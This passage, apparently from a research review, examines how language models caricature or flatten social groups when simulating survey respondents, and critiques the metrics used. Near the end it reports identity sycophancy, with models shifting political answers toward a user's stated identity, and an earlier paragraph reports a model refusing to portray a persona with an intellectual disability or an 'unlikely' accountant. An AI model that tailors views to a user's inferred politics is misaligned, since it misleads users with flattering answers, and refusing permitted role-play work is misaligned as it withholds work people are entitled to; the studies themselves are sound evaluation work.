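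In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average exaggeration scores. In the interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. The man and woman personas had the lowest scores. In a discussion of how to read guitar music, one simulated nonbinary person praised the instrument for allowing self-expression that "transcends the limits of gender". The simulated men mostly discussed whether the guide was easy to follow.

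General topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and the highest scores came from broad, uncontroversial subjects such as health and relationships. Cheng and colleagues then tested five levels of detail, from the single word "health" to a question about the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a very dark period. Exaggeration fell as the topics became more specific, so they recommend using specific topics in simulations. However, a detailed question also gives the answer more words to repeat, so part of the fall may come from the wording rather than a better portrayal of the person.

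A counterexample from Cheng and colleagues shows the main limit of their exaggeration score. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic, it produced comments about how a new vacuum cleaner had improved her cleaning routine. Simulations of the other personas did not focus on housework in this way. Cheng and colleagues also found various other gender stereotypes in the "woman" texts, yet these texts had low exaggeration scores. The score rises when a persona crowds out the topic, so a comment that stays on topic can score low even if it is thoroughly sexist.

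The measure can also make a faithful simulation look like a caricature. If real 80-year-olds often mention their age when they discuss health, a model that simulates them faithfully will do so too, and its score will move towards the persona end of the axis. GPT-4 supplied both ends of that axis, so the formula cannot distinguish a real tendency from an invented one. A low score is evidence that the model has answered the question, but an evaluator needs human text to check whether it answered as members of the group would.

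### Stereotypes with nothing behind them

Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, looked for stereotypes about pictures on which social groups have no established views to caricature. They used four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks. Three hundred people each looked at four pictures and, for each one, named three objects, three concepts and a feeling it brought to mind. Another 1,500 people predicted the answers of members of two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, or morning people and night people.

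GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama 3.2 11B, a small Meta model, did both tasks. When they gave direct answers, the prompt assigned them an identity, such as "You are a Republican". When they predicted both groups' answers, they had no persona and received the same instructions as the human participants.

Zhao and colleagues measured how far apart the groups' answers were by giving each set of words to a language model and asking which group it came from. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini identified the right group. A result near 50% means it could do little better than guess.

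| Whose answers | Politics | Gender | Personality | City or country | Morning or night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 49.3% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| People, predicting groups | 65.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, as a member | 50.5% | 50.9% | 77.3% | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting groups | 90.4% | 84.9% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.2, as a member | 64.0% | 59.9% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 65.0% |
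| Llama 3.2, predicting groups | 79.3% | 90.4% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 85.7% |

People's own answers barely revealed their group. The groups were moderately distinct in people's predictions and much more distinct in the models' predictions. When Zhao and colleagues mapped the answers by meaning, people's predictions were fairly close to the actual answers, while the models' predictions often fell in different parts of the map. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that people exaggerate stereotypes and that models "hallucinate" them, meaning that the models' predictions include group differences with no basis in the human answers.

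GPT-4o mini showed almost no political or gender stereotyping when it spoke as a group member, but a great deal when it predicted what members would say. This matters for persona-conditioned evaluation because a model judge that has to guess a user's preference is doing something closer to prediction. Speaking as a member didn't always prevent stereotyping, though. Zhao and colleagues describe the models' direct answers as close to chance in most domains, which fits GPT-4o mini's result on politics better than it fits Llama's 72.9% on city and country people.

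The classifier is itself a language model, so it can detect a difference that matches its own associations and miss a real one that doesn't. The 49.3% for people's political answers therefore doesn't prove that Republicans and Democrats see the same things in an inkblot. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with Llama as the classifier and got the same broad pattern, but Llama may share many of GPT-4o mini's associations. They also falsely told the people making predictions that research had found significant differences between the groups. That probably encouraged stereotyping, though the models received the same instructions.

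Human answers might vary more because 300 people have 300 different biographies, while the model has only a label. To address this, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini one participant's answers to three pictures and asked for that person's answer to a fourth. The results were more varied than with a label but still less varied than the human answers. In their abstract, they call this fine-tuning and report that the models continued to hallucinate stereotypes after it, but in the methods section they describe only examples placed in the prompt. The answers were also nearly as similar between groups as within them, which is evidence that the model flattened the answers rather than inventing group differences.

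### Later tests

Researchers have run only some of these tests on newer models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) studied five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for personas covering 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. Nonbinary personas received the least varied self-descriptions and the most words that set them apart from male personas. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did poorly. These groups overlap with those that GPT-4 exaggerated most in CoMPosT. Although the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups.

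Lutz and colleagues found less stereotyping when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" or presented the identity as an answer in an interview. This is further evidence for the naming remedy, from later models and more groups. Larger models weren't necessarily better. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters did better than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

However, Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare with the models'. They assumed that a model's self-descriptions should not differ solely by race or gender, so a model that ignored the persona would do well on these measures. A name may reduce stereotyping partly because it is a weaker signal of identity. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Lutz and colleagues found that names also brought the models' survey answers closer to those of real groups.

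*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral wrote as people with conditions such as autism, blindness and depression. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The real posts often contained negative emotions and signs of depression, which the models tended to leave out in favor of something more uplifting. A flattering portrait can therefore be a stereotype too. Part of the gap may arise because people often go to Reddit for help with a problem, while the prompts asked only for a social media post.

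Some models refuse to write as certain people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce a persona with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotyping vulnerable groups. It also reports refusals of personas that seemed contradictory, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. Such accountants exist, so excluding them reduces a simulation's variety before it generates any answers.

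*Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many model-driven characters, reran CoMPosT, but with GPT-3.5, an older model than the GPT-4 used in the original study. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) places caricatured personas in simulated social networks and finds that the personas' internal instructions, and not just their demographic labels, were the main cause of polarised networks. Researchers could then mistake polarisation caused by their own prompts for a finding about society.

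These later studies found evidence of flattening and stereotyped differences in some models released after 2023, mostly small or open ones. None of them compares a newer model's answers with both group members' own words and outsiders' imitations of those members. The misportrayal counts still cover only four models from the summer of 2023, so they don't measure how often a leading model of 2026 would write like an outsider.

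## Exaggerated and erased differences between groups in survey answers

Survey answers from language models can erase some differences between people and exaggerate others. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that simulated respondents agree with one another more than real people do. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports that models place Republicans and Democrats further apart than they are in a national election survey, and further apart than people guess they are. The same set of answers can show both problems, because people differ within groups as well as between them.

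### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of answers is. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a group in which a share p says yes has a variance of

p(1 − p)

The variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.25 when a group splits evenly and 0 when everyone agrees. In the example from the first section, 60% of group A and 40% of group B say yes, so the variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The groups are the same size, so the whole population splits evenly and its variance is 0.25. The remaining 0.01 is the variance between the groups, which is the square of each group's 0.1 distance from the overall 50%. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance.

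Now suppose a model says yes 90% of the time for group A and 10% of the time for group B. Overall support is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but the variance within groups has fallen to 0.09 and the variance between them has risen to 0.16, so group membership explains 64% of the total. The same change can look like flattening within group A, where dissenters have fallen from four in ten to one in ten, and like caricature when A is compared with B, because the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 80. A pollster who checks only the overall result would find no error.

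When two groups are the same size and answers split evenly overall, the share of variance that group membership explains is the square of the gap between the groups. A gap four times too large therefore makes the share sixteen times too large, so the same exaggeration looks much worse when reported as explained variance than when reported in percentage points.

The two faults can occur separately. In the example, widening the gap between the groups reduces the variance within them because overall support stays at 50%. A model that answers yes for everybody erases differences both between and within groups. On a seven-point scale, a model whose answers cluster around the middle can do the same.

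### Partisans who agree too much

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured both exaggerated differences between parties and reduced variation within them. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys, and collected one answer per question for each respondent. In the models' answers, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as among the real respondents, and the standard deviation within each party was 41% to 91% of the human figure. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance as it did among people. Chance can't account for much of this, because two human samples of the same size differed by at most 9% on the party gap and 20% on the variance explained.

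The simulated partisans were also too consistent across issues. Correlations between their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real people. Bang and colleagues compare this with the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that it is mostly people who follow politics closely who have consistent ideologies. Almost all of the simulated respondents answered like such people.

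GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model they queried in October 2026, was the most extreme on all these measures. However, they tested it on only one survey, and it answered all 14 questions in a single reply, while the two open models answered each question separately. Answering all the questions at once may encourage consistency, so the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-6.1-Sol has a more stereotyped view of partisans.

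Researchers can add variety to simulated answers by raising the temperature, writing a backstory for each respondent, or telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these methods lowered the correlations mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. In one of the surveys, most of the real respondents had answered the same questions again ten days later. With these methods, simulated respondents from Qwen, one of the open models, were only 33% to 59% as consistent as those people. Random answers can reproduce a group's overall split, such as 60/40, even if no simulated member holds a stable opinion.

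Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona stable differences, such as a level of interest in politics and a few stated departures from the party line. At the same level of consistency, their method came closest to the human correlations in all six combinations of open model and survey. They also adjusted every method's answers to match each party's totals in a separate half of the human sample, so the size of the party gap came from real data and not from the model.

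A chatbot that exaggerates a group's views can still be more accurate than people's existing beliefs about that group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats badly underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly shopping when they guessed how a typical Republican would answer questions about it. A chatbot playing a Republican gave more extreme answers than actual Republicans did, but its answers were much closer to theirs than the Democrats' guesses were. Republicans already had a fairly accurate idea of Democrats' views, so they had less to learn from the chatbot playing a Democrat.

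### A lookup table as the competitor

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked whether simulated respondents are better than a table of what similar people usually say. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described a real respondent's demographics and asked for either a single answer or a probability for every option.

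The competitor, called the demographic lookup baseline, uses no language model. For the American survey, it takes half of the respondents and finds the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses degree and race alone, and if there are still too few matches, it uses the most common answer overall. It uses these answers to predict those of people in the other half. The version for the World Values Survey starts with country, education and age group.

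On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model tied with it and the worst scored 49.6%. A standard logistic regression using the same demographics scored 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table scored about 39% and the models between 17% and 28%.

Always predicting a group's most common answer maximizes accuracy, so losing to a table of those answers doesn't prove that a model represents the group badly. Log loss is a fairer test. The lookup table won on that too, but by less, with 0.81 against 0.84 for the best models on the American questions. The table also has the advantage of using real people's answers to the question, which a simulation usually lacks. It therefore can't help with a survey that nobody has run, which is the main use for simulated respondents. But the comparison shows that if a company reports that its simulated customers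 predict 59% of answers correctly, that figure means little by itself.

### The stereotyping index

Chen, Zhu and Zheng measure exaggeration with the share of variance that group membership explains, which statisticians write as η² (eta squared):

η² = variance between groups / total variance

The stereotyping index is the model's figure minus the human one:

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

The model that answers 90/10 has an index of 0.64 − 0.04, or 0.60. A positive index means that someone's group predicts the simulated answer better than it predicts the real one.

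The exaggeration is most striking for confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variance among real Americans but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether men should work while women look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the variance in real people's answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

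The typical result was much milder. Across models and prompts, the median index ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 on the American survey and from 0.03 to 0.14 on the World Values Survey, excluding one condition in which 85% of replies were invalid.

Some of this exaggeration may come from the instruction in the single-answer prompt to "predict how this specific person would answer". On the 60/40 question, the prediction most likely to be right is yes for every member of A and no for every member of B, so group membership explains 100% of the variance in the predictions. The lookup table would do just as badly on the index for the same reason, even though its figures come from real people. The index was also positive when the models gave probabilities, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation.

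The sample sizes also favour a positive index. The human figures use every eligible respondent, while the model figures use about 100 simulated people per question. In a small sample, groups differ by luck. If n people fall into k groups that have nothing to do with their answers, the groups will still explain, on average,

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

of the variance. With seven political categories and 100 people, that is 6/99, or about 6%. This can't account for the 67% in the bank question, but it is about as large as many of the median results on the American survey. The confidence intervals don't correct for it, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated them by resampling the same small set of simulated people. Bang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each simulation with human samples of equal size.

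### What a marketing team would conclude

Companies often use surveys to decide which group of customers to target, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng worked out what would happen if a team relied on simulated answers instead. For each question and demographic characteristic, they identified the group most likely to answer at the high end of the scale and measured the gap between it and the least likely group.

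Overall, the paper reports that the models inflate the gaps between groups two to fourfold. For Sonnet 4.6 with the single-answer prompt, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. It picked the wrong group in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the World Values Survey cases. In 28% of all World Values Survey cases, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where the real groups differed by no more than 10. For two other models, that share was as high as 41%. On a question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated ones differed by 74.

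Sample size matters even more here because the calculation picks out the highest and lowest groups. If 100 people are split evenly into seven groups, each group has about 14 members. Even if exactly half of each group's population would give the high answer, the highest and lowest samples would differ by about 36 points on average. Models' answers vary less than people's, which reduces the noise, but small samples could still produce some of the inflated gaps and invented splits. They are unlikely to explain a gap of 74 points.

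The wrong-group figures also give every mistake the same weight. Targeting the second-place group when it trails by one point makes almost no difference to the company, but it counts as the same error as missing a group that leads by 20 points.

More capable models did no better on the stereotyping index. When the models gave probabilities, Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys (0.10 against 0.06). When they gave single answers on the World Values Survey, the larger Llama had a median of 0.14 and the smaller one had 0.03.

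### Real differences that disappear

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite problem. They tested eleven open models on two American surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. The models received each real respondent's demographic profile and eight of their earlier answers. Where two real groups differed reliably by at least 5 points, the typical difference in the models' answers was only about a fifth as large. Like Chae and colleagues, they call this loss of differences between groups flattening.

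Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models put the percentage higher among atheists.

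The median language model reproduced 76% of the real differences between groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. (A difference counted as reproduced if it was reliable, at least 5 points, and in the right direction.) A statistical model that Wang, Shan and Ku fitted to human answers reproduced 77% of the attitude differences from the same information, so the language models mostly missed patterns that exist. Demographic labels may still be more useful for questions about circumstances, because income puts a fairly tight limit on what someone can save, while religion is only a loose guide to views on pensions.

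Part of the conflict with *When Synthetic Users Fail* comes from how Wang, Shan and Ku chose their comparisons. They calculated the one-fifth figure only from pairs of groups that really differ, so it leaves out any split a model invents on a question where the groups agree. The bank question, where exaggeration was worst, is close to such a case.

The results also depend on which groups are compared. Flattening was most severe for religion and ethnic origin, while Bang and colleagues measured exaggeration between political parties. A model could easily give stereotyped answers for Republicans yet barely capture how Catholics and atheists differ on pensions.

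How an evaluator collects answers can also change whether a model appears to flatten or exaggerate the differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku used the probability that each model gave to every option. They warn that drawing one answer per respondent, as Pew Research Center did in its 2026 test of simulated panelists, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. Suppose the real gap between groups A and B is 20 points, and a model gives yes a probability of 52% for A and 48% for B. Measured by these probabilities, the gap is 4 points, a fifth of the real one. If an evaluator instead asks the same model for its most likely answer, it says yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B, so the gap is 100 points, five times the real one.

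That can't be the whole explanation, because Bang and colleagues sampled the open models' answers in proportion to their probabilities and still found exaggerated party gaps. The three studies used different questions, groups and models, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

In all five model families that Wang, Shan and Ku tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences on the inequality survey. Models may get the direction of a difference right more easily than its size. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* reports that simulated respondents predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four characteristics tested. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance.

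### Countries pushed apart and pulled together

Chae and colleagues propose a measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP), which compares the differences between simulated countries with the differences between the real ones.

The first step is to calculate, for each question q and country c, the share of people who chose each option. Call this set of shares p(c,q). Averaging it over all the countries, with equal weight for each, gives the centre m(q). The next step is to measure how far each country is from the centre with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

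D(p, m) = H((p + m) / 2) − [H(p) + H(m)] / 2

Here H is entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread over the options. It is calculated as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share choosing option i. The divergence is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no options in common. Cultural Divergence (CD) is its average over all countries and questions:

CD = mean of D(p(c,q), m(q))

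CDP is the ratio of the simulated figure to the human one, as a percentage:

CDP = CD(simulated) / CD(human)

A result below 100% means that the simulation understates the differences between countries, and a result above 100% means that it exaggerates them.

Chae and colleagues applied this to six World Values Survey questions in six countries and 50 personality questions in three. Four models each simulated 300 people per country. When the prompt named only the country, the simulated divergence was 184% to 501% of the human divergence. When the prompt also gave details such as age, job, religion, political leaning and personality, the figure was 14% to 59%. CDP grows roughly with the square of the differences when changes are modest, so the simulated differences were about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size with only the country named, and about 0.4 to 0.8 times with the added details.

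The country-only prompt told the model to be "an average human being" from the country. Giving the same typical answer all 300 times would be a reasonable way to follow that instruction. If the model does this and the typical answers for two countries differ, the simulated answers will barely overlap, even if real people in both countries give a wide range of answers. The loss of variety within countries may have caused much of the exaggerated difference between them.

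The detailed personas usually did best on ordinary measures, which compare each simulated country's answers with the real country's. They had the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven of the eight combinations of model and survey, and the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence in six. An evaluator who relied on those measures would usually choose the method that erased most of the difference between countries.

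The 60/40 example shows how this can happen. In the table, the distance from the real answers is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each simulated group and its real counterpart.

| Model says yes for A / B | Variance within groups | Variance explained by group | Distance from real answers | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% (faithful) | 0.24 | 4% | 0 | 100% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0.007 | 0% |
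| 80% / 60% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.032 | 121% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.09 | 64% | 0.091 | about 2,000% |
| 40% / 60% | 0.24 | 4% | 0.029 | 100% |

The model that answers 50/50 treats the two groups as identical, but its answers are much closer to the real ones than those of the 80/60 model, which keeps the 20-point gap but overstates support in both groups. This is because the distance measure penalises any error in a group's answers, whether or not it affects the gap. When the real groups are similar, erasing the gap is a small error.

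Chae and colleagues confirmed this with real survey data. Moving every country's answers 20% of the way towards the centre reduced CDP to 62% on the World Values Survey, but the new answers' distance from the originals was only 0.5% of the typical distance for the models they tested. Erasing the differences between countries completely produced a distance of only 9.3% of the typical one on the World Values Survey and 2.3% on the personality questions. The models' other errors were so large that losing every national difference would hardly have changed the score.

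A model that swaps the two groups still gets a perfect CDP of 100%, as the last row of the table shows, because CDP measures how far each group is from the centre, but not on which side. A model can also have a good CDP when its answers are poor. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 99% on the World Values Survey with short personas expanded into character profiles, but its answers were the third furthest from the real ones among the twelve results on that survey.

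The detailed personas may also have flattened differences partly because of how Chae and colleagues built them. They drew the jobs, religions and political leanings from one fixed list instead of from data about each country, so the simulated Kenyans had the same mix of backgrounds as the simulated Germans. Personas that matched each country's real population might preserve more of the difference between countries. All four models were open-weight, with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and the prompts were in English, so the percentages may not apply to leading commercial models.

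### The pairs of groups that disagree most

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether models distinguish between the groups that disagree most in real life. They used the political questions in OpinionQA, moral dilemmas about who should live or die, and ratings of how attractive websites look. They defined groups by up to four characteristics, such as age, education, income and religion. They then ranked pairs of groups by how much their real members disagreed, and had models answer as each group in the high-disagreement pairs.

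For a pair of groups g and h, the separation is the average distance between their answers over all the shared questions:

D(g, h) = mean of d(P(g,s), P(h,s))

where P(g,s) is the distribution of group g's answers to question s, and d is a measure of distance suited to the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated this once from human answers and once from the model's, then took the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation near 1 would mean that the pairs furthest apart among people were also furthest apart in the model.

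The correlations ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o on the website ratings, to 0.30, for a small Qwen model on OpinionQA before any training to follow instructions. The larger Qwen model's correlation on OpinionQA was 0.14 before that training and −0.12 after it. This is consistent with the suspicion, raised about flattening in free text, that later training is partly responsible. The two versions of Llama don't provide useful evidence on this question, because the published table gives both the same correlation on OpinionQA, −0.2646, which may be a copying error.

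Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as evidence that models make different groups sound alike, but a correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the gaps, not their overall size. The correlation would be 1 whether a model cut every gap to a fifth of its real size or doubled it. The weak correlations therefore show that the models did not preserve which of these pairs disagree most, but not whether the models shrank or exaggerated the differences.

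The selection of pairs also makes a high correlation hard to achieve. If the chosen pairs all differ by 40 to 45 points in the human data, for example, an error of a few points in the model's answers is enough to change their order. Some pairs probably also ranked at the top by luck, since a group defined by four characteristics may contain few people. A model could therefore do badly on this test even if it separates strongly opposed groups from mildly opposed ones quite well.

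## How answers shift when the user states an identity

A model's answers can shift towards a user's politics even when nobody has asked it to play a role. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic documented this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave models short biographies of invented users, followed by political questions, and the answers tended to match the politics of the biography.

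A model may produce a result like this by repeating an opinion the user has already expressed, or by inferring the user's opinion from a label and matching its answer to it. Only the second is identity sycophancy, so later researchers have tried to separate the two.

### Identity and opinion varied separately

Fu and colleagues used 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote each dilemma and a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, manufacturers' compliance costs rise by 12% after stricter air quality standards, while investment in new renewable energy projects rises by 22%.

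Each of 13 models had to give its opinion of the news item in at most 200 words. At baseline, it saw only the item. In the other conditions it also saw a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion from a user who revealed no identity, or both. The types came from the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three model judges scored every answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the shift was

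Δ = score with the added information − score at baseline

All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's type, even though the user had said nothing about the news in this condition. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, moved up to 9 points right for right-leaning types and 7 points left for left-leaning ones. Fu and colleagues measure each model's susceptibility as the gap between its rightward and leftward shifts, which was 15.8 for Kimi and 4.6 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

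With stated opinions, the order reversed. Llama's gap was 10.3, while Kimi's was −5.2, so Kimi leaned left when the user argued from the right and right when the user argued from the left. A benchmark built only on stated opinions would therefore miss Kimi's larger problem, its susceptibility to identity. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to opinion was −0.76, though the sample is small and a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to −0.9. The data are good evidence that the two susceptibilities don't rise together, and weaker evidence that a model with a lot of one will have little of the other.

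When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, moved 6.8. Kimi's result is ambiguous because it tends to move against stated opinions anyway. GPT-OSS has no such tendency, so it seems to have responded more to the label than to the user's argument.

Giving the model its own political persona did little to prevent this. Five of the models repeated the test with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona changed their starting answers, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's information moved those answers.

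### How much of the shift did the prompt ask for?

The system prompt told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". A human columnist with that brief would probably tailor the analysis to the reader described. The prompt also told the model not to mention the user's social category, so a model that tailored its answer could not say so.

The background also gave the models poll results about the user's group, not just its name. The profile of Faith and Flag Conservatives says that 75% of them favour military strength over diplomacy and that they strongly support Donald Trump, so a model commenting on foreign policy doesn't have to supply a stereotype of its own. The experiment still shows models treating a fact about a group as a fact about the user, but it doesn't show how they would respond if the user said only "I'm a conservative".

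Some models may have taken the profile as a role to play. Six of the 13 shifted their answers less for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for Committed Conservatives, who are less extreme. Fu and colleagues found that the affected models discussed Faith and Flag Conservatives from the outside instead of speaking as one, which they did not see with Committed Conservatives. A model that adopts the user's persona has misunderstood whose opinion it should give, which is a different mistake from trying to please the user.

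Fu and colleagues put the identity in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message. Models differ in how much weight they give to each location, and this alone could produce a negative correlation between susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to opinion. To check, they moved the identity into the user's message for one model and the opinion into the system prompt for another, with 30 items each. Both effects remained. But they didn't test whether Llama would respond more to an identity in the user's message, so placement could still explain part of the contrast between models.

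The scoring is another weakness, and it makes the size of the shifts less believable than their direction. The judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.63 with ratings by three human volunteers on 100 answers, all from the condition with both an identity and an opinion. Nobody compared the judges with people on the answers that followed an identity alone. The paper's worked example also suggests that the scores exaggerate how far an answer leans. Llama, answering a conservative user who had complained about the air quality rules, called the rules well-intentioned, raised concerns about small businesses and suggested weighing the environment against local economies. The judges gave this answer +8.5, in a band reserved for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first, but it reads as more cautious than that.

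The judges also marked answers for structural bias, which means treating one position as the only defensible one, and for selection bias, which means leaving out one side's facts.

| What the model knows about the user | Structural bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 49% | 39% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that identity-driven answers look more balanced and are therefore harder to detect. That is true compared with opinion-driven answers, but stating an identity still doubled selection bias on average, and the effect varied widely between models. On economic questions, it raised selection bias from 8% to 52% for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that was also one of the judges, and from 0% to 4% for IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. Users may also not notice the shift simply because they see only their own answers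 and would have to compare them with what the same model told someone else.

### Asking for the model's own view

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used a prompt that invites much less tailoring. The user says, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and the model picks an answer to a survey question. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 Pew questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to those of real Democratic supporters or real Republican supporters.

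In a separate test on 30 of the questions, the models had to say which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The last column of the table gives the average result.

| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats | Asker wants the Democratic answer, according to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

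The shift occurs even when the user explicitly asks for the model's own opinion, and it can be large enough to reverse the model's apparent politics. The prompt still includes the user's political allegiance, but nothing about the issue in question.

The conservative label moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning asker when nobody identifies themselves. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Alternatively, the models may lean left by default and so have little to change for a progressive user.

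Törnberg and Schimmel support their explanation by noting that the models furthest to the left at baseline moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80 across six models). But if the conservative label brings every model to roughly the same place, those that start further left must move further, regardless of why they started there. We therefore can't use the correlation to distinguish between the two explanations.

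The answer a model gives when the user states no identity is an awkward baseline for measuring identity sycophancy. A shift away from it may reflect both the stated identity and the loss of an assumption the model had already made about the user. Comparing the answers given to two users with different stated identities gives a cleaner measure.

### Ideology and demographics

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift towards the political position that a conversation signals. They wrote 2,700 biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, and placed them before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. One pair describes a Black man in his 40s with a secondary education, who is liberal in one version and conservative in the other.

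Six open models gave liberal and conservative users answers that differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The gap was smaller for two recent commercial models, at 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained. No other characteristic, including race, gender, age and education, explained more than 2%.

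This is fairly reassuring about demographic stereotypes, at least on political survey questions, because the models' answers did not shift much with the user's race or age. However, the analysis averages over all the ideologies in the biographies. When a biography already says the user is conservative, her race adds less information about the answer she wants, so a biography that mentioned only race could have a larger effect.

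The prompt also goes straight from "I am" to a survey question beginning "Do you favor". A model could reasonably treat this as a request to fill in the survey for the man in the biography. That makes the 2026 gaps harder to interpret than Törnberg and Schimmel's results, because some of what looks like sycophancy may be role-play.

Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words, so deleting the biography from a prompt doesn't delete all the political information. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed the wording of otherwise identical questions, for instance from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". This moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the commercial ones. The terms aren't perfectly equivalent, so some of the change could be a response to what the new wording implies.

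### Profiles that match the user

A shift in stance shows that the model has adapted, but not that any particular answer is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. A model judge decides which cases count, using prior annotations of whether each claim is valid. The judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

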